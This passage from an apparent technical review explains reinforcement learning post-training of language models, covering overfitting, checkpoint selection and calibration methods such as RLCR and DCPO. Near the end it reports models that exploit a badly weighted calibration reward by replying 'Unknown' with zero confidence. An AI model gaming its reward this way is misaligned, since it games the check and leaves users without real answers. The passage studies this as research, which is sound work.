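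That explains how the model can keep changing, but not why the changes help on other problems. The model may learn general habits, such as finishing its working and stating the answer clearly. Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong labels improved accuracy on a first attempt, and that rewarding a model only for putting its answer in a box, right or wrong, did at least as well. A single problem could teach such habits without teaching new mathematics.

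A training reward that has stopped rising is therefore not proof that the model has begun to overfit.

### Why reward and entropy aren't enough

Training reward can also rise while accuracy falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which this happened for 1,302 steps. The reward measures how well the model does on its training problems, as scored by the answer key or rule used in training, so it can't be used to detect mistakes in that key or to measure how the model does on other problems.

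Entropy has a different weakness. It falls whether a model settles on the one method that works or on a method that only happens to fit the practice problems. As the column example showed, a policy with no entropy can be the best one.

Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's at every k, so the loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

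Aphale and Liu had a more striking failure when they took the checkpoint with 5.8 supervised passes and raised its entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to every possible token. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 60.0%, the highest in the study, but its best pass@10 during GRPO was only 21.4%, the lowest. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, so if the two tests are comparable, the model must have got much worse before the first test at step 50. A missing training signal can't have been the original cause, because at a 60% success rate, fewer than 2% of groups would have answers that all scored the same. This was a single run, but high entropy and high pass@1 before GRPO were both misleading signs of how well training would go.

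In a healthy run, the reward rises and entropy falls, but the same can happen in a run that is overfitting. To tell them apart, the developer also needs results on problems the model hasn't trained on.

### Choosing a checkpoint on held-out tasks

The usual method is to save checkpoints during training, test each on held-out tasks, and keep the highest-scoring one. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for agents that repair machine-learning programs. Another agent first plants bugs in a working program. The 9-billion-parameter repair agent then earns reward for restoring the program's performance and, in most stages, for the share of bugs that a language model judges it has fixed.

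Wu and colleagues trained one agent on easy tasks, one on hard tasks, and one on easy, medium and hard tasks in turn. Held-out performance eventually fell in all three runs. It declined after step 150 for the agent trained on easy tasks and dropped sharply after step 400 for the one trained on hard tasks. The third agent began to decline after 72 steps of its final stage. Wu and colleagues call this overfitting, which is plausible because the third agent practised on only 40 programs. At ten tasks per step, a stage of 100 steps returns to each program about 25 times.

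The researchers used held-out tasks to select a version of each agent from before its performance declined. But these tasks had the same difficulty as the training tasks, so the researchers couldn't use them to tell whether an agent had become too specialised. To check for that, they tested the selected agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems.

| Training | Selected checkpoint | SWE-bench Lite problems solved |
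|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.3% |
| Supervised training only | – | 18.3% |
| Easy tasks | Step 150 | 17.0% |
| Hard tasks | Step 400 | 22.0% |
| Easy, medium and hard in turn | Step 72 of the hard stage | 33.0% |

Two of the three agents scored below the original model, even at their best checkpoints. Supervised training probably caused much of that loss, since it lowered the score before reinforcement learning began. Only the agent trained on the full range of tasks recovered the loss and surpassed the original model. As with game levels, variety in training mattered more than stopping at the right time.

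The held-out score also has to match how people will use the model. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@1 was best at the end of training and pass@256 was best near the beginning. A late checkpoint is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants one reliable answer, though an early one might be better for a developer who can sample hundreds of answers and check them all.

Held-out scores are noisy too. If a model solves half of 40 held-out problems with one attempt each, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The best score among many checkpoints therefore tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on fresh problems. Sampling several answers per problem reduces some of this noise.

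### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint saves the best model so far but doesn't help the model improve further. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead restart training from an earlier checkpoint. Their agent answers research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. A language model, rather than a checking program, grades each answer from 0 to 1. Instead of GRPO, training uses an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts, without dividing by the standard deviation.

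Their rule compares moving averages of the entropy and the grade with their values w updates earlier. It acts only if both of these conditions hold for several checks in a row:

entropy then − entropy now ≥ δ₁

| grade now − grade then | ≤ δ₂

The first condition is a sharp fall in entropy, and the second is that the grade has stopped changing. If entropy falls while the grade is still rising, the agent is probably learning something useful, and training continues. If the grade levels off while entropy holds steady, the agent is still exploring and may improve.

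When the rule does trigger, it restores the model and optimiser from the last checkpoint before the collapse. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced by a quarter. Tai and colleagues prefer this to a strong bonus from the start, which could stop the agent from fully using a method it has just discovered.

In the main run, training restarted from step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent did better on validation questions than in the original continuation. However, the evidence comes from one restart and only five further steps, though each step involved 512 long attempts. The restart also changed two settings at once, so the lower learning rate may explain some of the improvement.

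The rule detects stalled exploration, not overfitting. An agent that has nearly reached the maximum grade also has a flat grade and falling entropy, so the rule could undo a successful run. The rule would also miss an agent whose training grade keeps rising while its held-out results get worse. If the answer key is wrong, the model may learn the same mistakes again after going back to an earlier checkpoint.

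## Language models that grow surer of their answers during reinforcement learning

A reasoning model whose answers become less varied during training will look more confident. Whether it is overconfident depends on how often those answers are right and how researchers measure confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B". Researchers could measure its confidence in three ways:

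- token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the token "B", say 99%
- agreement among samples, which is the share of repeated attempts that end in "B", say 14 out of 20, or 70%
- stated confidence, which is a percentage the model writes after its answer, say 85%

Token probability requires no extra computation, but it measures confidence only in the exact wording of an answer. Measuring agreement requires sampling many answers and having a way to tell when two of them mean the same thing. A stated percentage is easy for users to read, but the model has to learn to match it to how often its answers are right.

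Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree widely. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on five sets of maths problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25 when confidence was taken from token probabilities and 0.37 when it was taken from percentages the model stated. The stated percentages also barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.53, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.5 for guessing.

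### Why a right-or-wrong reward never favours doubt

The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

Penalising wrong answers would discourage models from guessing when they are unsure. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.2 on average and one with an 80% chance scores 0.2.

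The right-or-wrong reward also doesn't depend on any confidence percentage the model states. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the stated confidence was 10% or 99%, so training doesn't push stated confidence up or down, and any change in it is a side effect. Training does directly raise the probabilities of the tokens in a correct answer.

Without an entropy bonus, a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same full reward as one that always gives a single correct response. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that the best policy must put all its probability on one response. But as the example of methods A and B showed, GRPO tends to favour whichever correct response is already common. Being nearly certain of a response is no problem on a training question the model always gets right, but it becomes overconfidence on a similar question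 where the same response is wrong, much as the clothing-label agent repeated its mistakes on new pictures.

### Whether training makes calibration worse

Ma and colleagues first tested several untrained base models on problems from the AMC maths competitions, and all of them had an ECE above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the spread of confidence values shrank.

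The model also became more accurate, so rising confidence doesn't by itself mean worse calibration. The researchers measured overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over the five sets of problems.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | PCE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
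| Token probability | 49.0%, 60.4% | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.31, 0.36 |
| Stated percentage | 46.4%, 57.4% | 0.44, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.36 |

Overconfidence rose only when measured by token probability; when measured by stated percentage, both errors fell. The PCE figures also need some caution because they don't fit the paper's formula. The formula adds up some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can't be larger than ECE, but for token probability the reported PCE after training is well above the ECE. The researchers may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins, in which case PCE could rise just because mildly overconfident bins became accurate and dropped out of the average.

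Tests on unfamiliar kinds of problems give clearer evidence of harm. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model either on maths or on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Both teams measured stated confidence before and after RLVR.

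| Training | Test problems | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani) | Same kind | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 |
| HotpotQA (Damani) | Other kinds | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Maths (Damani) | Same kind | 56.1%, 72.9% | 0.39, 0.26 |
| Maths (Damani) | Other kinds | 47.8%, 52.5% | 0.45, 0.49 |
| Maths (Wang) | Same kind | 59.3%, 64.2% | 0.34, 0.32 |
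| Maths (Wang) | Other kinds | 45.4%, 43.9% | 0.47, 0.52 |

In all three cases, ECE fell on the kind of problem the model had trained on and rose on the others. Accuracy on familiar problems rose towards the model's confidence, which was already too high, but accuracy on unfamiliar problems changed little. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model had not been trained to state its confidence, so they added a sentence after its answer to prompt for it.

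### Why GRPO finds few doubtful answers to reinforce

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, January 2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 training examples for each task. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about common sense and deciding whether a prompt is safe. The team measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. The table shows averages over the three models, and its last row is a modified version of GRPO that the team proposes.

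| Training | Common sense, accuracy | Common sense, ECE | Safety, accuracy | Safety, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.23 | 79.4% | 0.19 |
| Supervised | 76.3% | 0.07 | 86.5% | 0.04 |
| GRPO | 79.8% | 0.19 | 88.5% | 0.11 |
| GRPO with a decision-token loss | 78.4% | 0.13 | 88.9% | 0.08 |

On both tasks, GRPO's ECE is close to its error rate (about 20% and 11%), as expected for a model that is almost 100% confident in every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues accordingly attribute GRPO's small improvement in ECE to its higher accuracy.

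To find out why confidence stayed so high, they sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In between 95% and 99.9% of the responses, the models gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. GRPO can only reinforce responses that a model produces, and these models produced hardly any with moderate confidence.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to that conclusion. Any uncertainty shows up earlier, in which line of reasoning the model writes. Agreement among samples could detect this uncertainty, which the decision token's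 probability misses.

The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes the overconfidence. The supervised models answered directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so the reasoning probably explains some of the difference in calibration. The scarcity of moderately confident responses is also only one obstacle, because a right-or-wrong reward wouldn't favour them even if they were common.

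The modified version trains the decision token separately. The target is a probability of 1 if the decision is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. This roughly kept GRPO's accuracy on the safety task and lowered accuracy slightly on the common-sense task. But the targets themselves produce some overconfidence. For a decision that is right with probability p among m options, the average target is p + (1 − p)/m. With two options and p = 0.89, that is about 0.945, which is 0.055 too high. This gap could account for much of the remaining ECE of 0.08 on the safety task.

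### Dividing by the standard deviation

For questions with a random outcome, such as whether an experiment will succeed, GRPO has a separate fault. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability x that an event happens. The reward is log x if it happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't. For an event with true probability p, the average reward is

p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x)

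which is highest at x = p. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

GRPO samples a group of predictions for each question and scores them all against the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The table gives the advantage of the 90% prediction.

| Method | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
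|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's average | 0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.28 |

Without the division, the 90% prediction gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't, so on average training makes that prediction less likely. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the prediction gains more often than it loses, training then reinforces it even though it is wrong.

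For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the average advantage as approximately

p (log x − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(log(1 − x) − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it doesn't. The derivation leaves out a small constant that GRPO adds to the divisor. The division changes the weights on the two outcomes from p and 1 − p to p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, so training pushes predictions towards

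(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

If the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and this is just p. The trouble starts once they cluster around some value x. A small change in x alters log x at a rate of 1/x and log(1 − x) at a rate of 1/(1 − x), so σ₁/σ₀ is about (1 − x)/x. Substituting this gives a simple rule for the odds, where the odds of x are x/(1 − x):

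odds of the target = odds of p × odds of x

When p = 0.7, predictions clustered at 0.7 move towards 0.84. Once they reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and then 0.97. The target keeps moving until it reaches 1, or 0 if p is below 0.5. It stays still only if p is exactly 0.5. Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback loop by simulation. They saw a similar bias with a reward based on squared error, which follows the same odds rule.

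PPO subtracts a critic's estimate from the reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other predictions in the group. Neither divides by the standard deviation, so the target stays at p.

### Synthetic data and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on 10,000 invented questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and the model could predict any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After GRPO training, it predicted 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for the rest. If true probabilities are spread evenly, such predictions differ from them by 0.24 on average, which matches the measured expected calibration error (ECE).

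In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of real experiments in which biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to lower the activity of one gene at a time in human cells. For each gene, the model gave the probability that lowering that gene's activity strongly affected a certain pattern of gene activity. The tests used genes that weren't in its training data.

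| Algorithm | Synthetic, ECE | Synthetic, accuracy | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%, so it doesn't show the problem at all. Clipping wasn't the cause, since changing the clipping limit in the synthetic test made almost no difference.

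The gene result comes from a late GRPO checkpoint, which the researchers tested to see what long training converges to. GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early, so early stopping would have reduced the harm. The researchers also balanced the data so that half of the examples had strong effects. Such effects are rare in real screens, so even the calibrated models would predict them too often there.

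Forecasts with more than two outcomes can go wrong in other ways. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches news articles and forecasts events from the betting site Polymarket. They prove that with many outcomes, the division pushes each forecast probability towards a value proportional to the true probability divided by that outcome's standard deviation. Depending on those standard deviations, the forecast can become too sharp, too flat or tilted towards the wrong outcome. In their tests, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome given the highest probability was correct.

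This explanation doesn't carry over directly to maths problems, where each response in a group is right or wrong on its own rather than sharing one random outcome with the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but harms training when they are noisy and close together. Researchers who reward calibration often leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues did. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves it out because it can magnify small differences in a calibration reward.

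### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. With "correct" equal to 1 or 0, the reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

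The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the likeliest answer still earns the most. For example, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 if the model states 80%, and 0.60 if it states 100%. An answer with a 50% chance can't earn more than 0.25.

RLCR is closely related to the quiz with penalties for wrong answers. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the rewards from such quizzes over different thresholds t always gives a reward that favours both accuracy and calibration. The RLCR reward is the average when t has a probability density of 2(1 − t) and the model answers whenever q exceeds t. Training with RLCR is therefore like training on many quizzes at once, most of them with mild penalties.

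The next table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and with RLVR plus a second model that learned to predict whether the first was right.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
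| Maths, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLVR and second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Maths, supervised warm-up and RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on unfamiliar problems is still high. On these problems, the model also gave high confidence to several mutually exclusive answers, so their confidences added up to more than 1.

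The RLCR models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, which might have improved their calibration even without the change in reward. Damani and colleagues tested this on the HotpotQA models. Prompting the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

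### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and calibration together makes the two goals interfere with each other. In their tests, RLCR lowered accuracy, most clearly on hard problems. Their alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), separates the two goals by basing the advantage for reasoning tokens only on correctness and the advantage for stated-confidence tokens only on calibration.

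| Method | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, five sets | ECE, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probability | 42.5% | 60.4% | 0.25 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 40.0% | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 60.8% | 0.13 |

Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.26. On a set of coding problems, accuracy was 32.0% with GRPO, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO.

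Some of RLCR's apparent loss in maths comes from comparing it with a version of GRPO that did not have to state a confidence. GRPO scored 3 points lower when it did have to, and RLCR was only 0.9 points below that version. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% is about two problems.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, but they treat accuracy as fixed when they work out the calibration update. Suppose a model is 90% confident and 60% accurate. Calibration training should lower its confidence, while accuracy training makes right answers more common, which raises average confidence if right answers tend to carry higher confidence. But if a tenth of the answers change from wrong to right, accuracy rises by 10 points and average confidence can't rise by more than 10, so the gap doesn't widen. The formula for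 RLCR's average reward also shows that both goals have the same best solution.

A likelier cause of any loss is that RLCR gives a weak signal on hard problems. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns

[1 − (1 − q)²] − [−q²] = 2q

more than a wrong one. At 90% confidence the difference is 1.8, but at 10% it is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. A model that correctly states low confidence on hard problems therefore has less incentive to get better at them. This fits the pattern in Ma and colleagues' results, where RLCR lost nothing on the easiest set. DCPO avoids the problem because its reasoning tokens always get the ordinary reward.

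Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's accuracy with the response's own correctness. Suppose 75% of a group's responses are right, the two are weighted equally, and the model can't tell which responses are right. The target is then 0.875 for right responses and 0.375 for wrong ones. With an absolute difference, the expected reward is highest when the model states the median target, 0.875. With a squared difference, it would be highest at the average target, 0.75, which matches the group's accuracy.

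Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in an independent comparison. They trained the same kind of model as Ma and colleagues, also on maths, and tested it on 16 sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.32 |
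| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |
| Supervised stage, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.17 |

It is therefore unclear whether separating the two goals is better. The answer may depend on how hard the problems are and on details of the training set-up. Both methods clearly reduced overconfidence in both studies.

### Confidence values the model never tries

The supervised stage in the table addresses a problem that a better reward can't solve alone. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of responses from Wang and colleagues' three base models included a confidence below 0.5. Even after RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

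Wang and colleagues explain this with the same kind of formula that explains why method A grew faster than method B. A confidence value that the model rarely outputs gets only small updates. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs a confidence of 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 30% in the other one. The update to the 30% value is about 0.004. If the model output each value half the time, the update would be about 0.11, or about 25 times as large.

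Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence, which weights the question's success rate and the response's own correctness equally. The training data contain the same number of examples for each target. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

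CalibSFT improved calibration for all five methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and slightly raised average accuracy. It was less reliable on its own, where it cut ECE on unfamiliar problems from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The confidences became more accurate on average but distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. In Damani and colleagues' maths experiment, a supervised warm-up on 500 examples before RLCR lowered accuracy on unfamiliar problems from 50.9% to 43.8%.

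### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A calibration term can reduce accuracy drastically if it is too strong. The easiest way to be perfectly calibrated is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is never better than a real attempt, since p² can't be negative. But if the designer doubles the Brier term, the average reward at q = p becomes

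p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is below one half. An attempt with a 30% chance of success is then worth −0.12, so a certain failure pays better. Damani and colleagues prove that the weight on the Brier term can't safely exceed 1, the value RLCR uses. A logarithmic penalty at full weight isn't safe, because it grows without limit. With that penalty, an attempt pays only if its chance of success is above about 65%.

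In July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested whether models find this loophole in practice. They trained three small models with various rewards, without GRPO's division. The table shows the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on two sets of maths problems and on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
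| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term (RLCR) | 74.8% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log penalty | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log penalty at 0.19 weight | 74.3% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 74.6% | 22.6% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

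Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the doubled Brier term, the HotpotQA model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula would suggest. The same reward did no harm on BigMath but reduced accuracy on DeepMath to zero, so success on one dataset doesn't show that a reward is safe on others. The small log penalty did little harm, probably because replying "Unknown" earns a higher reward on average than attempting an answer only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%.

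The Brier-log hybrid has no such loophole in theory, but it lost a lot of accuracy on DeepMath. This might be because the signal on hard problems is weak: at low confidence, the hybrid's extra reward for a right answer is only about half of RLCR's.

### Choosing which errors to accept

Rewards that make q = p the best choice can still differ in how they penalise small errors in q. Tan and colleagues ordered several of these rewards by whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. The trained models' confidence mostly followed the same order, and models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident. The designer of a medical system could therefore choose a reward that favours underconfidence, at the risk of sending more cases to a doctor than necessary.

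Asking for several answers can create another trade-off. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that the model lists several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average Brier score. On a medical task with three diagnoses per patient, the average number of correct diagnoses rose from 0.65 with three separate RLCR samples to 0.77 with one list. But the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer. On coding tasks, the first answer improved as well, from 27% to 48%.

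The designer may also want the stated confidence to match the model's own underlying confidence, which is called faithful calibration. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) combines a faithfulness term with Brier, correctness and format terms, and gives faithfulness a relatively high weight. The faithfulness and Brier terms can conflict. If a model gives the same answer in 95% of its attempts but is right only 60% of the time, a faithful confidence would be near 95% and a calibrated one 60%. Changing the terms' weights only moves the stated confidence between those two values. To satisfy both terms, training would have to change how often the model gives that answer or how often it is right.
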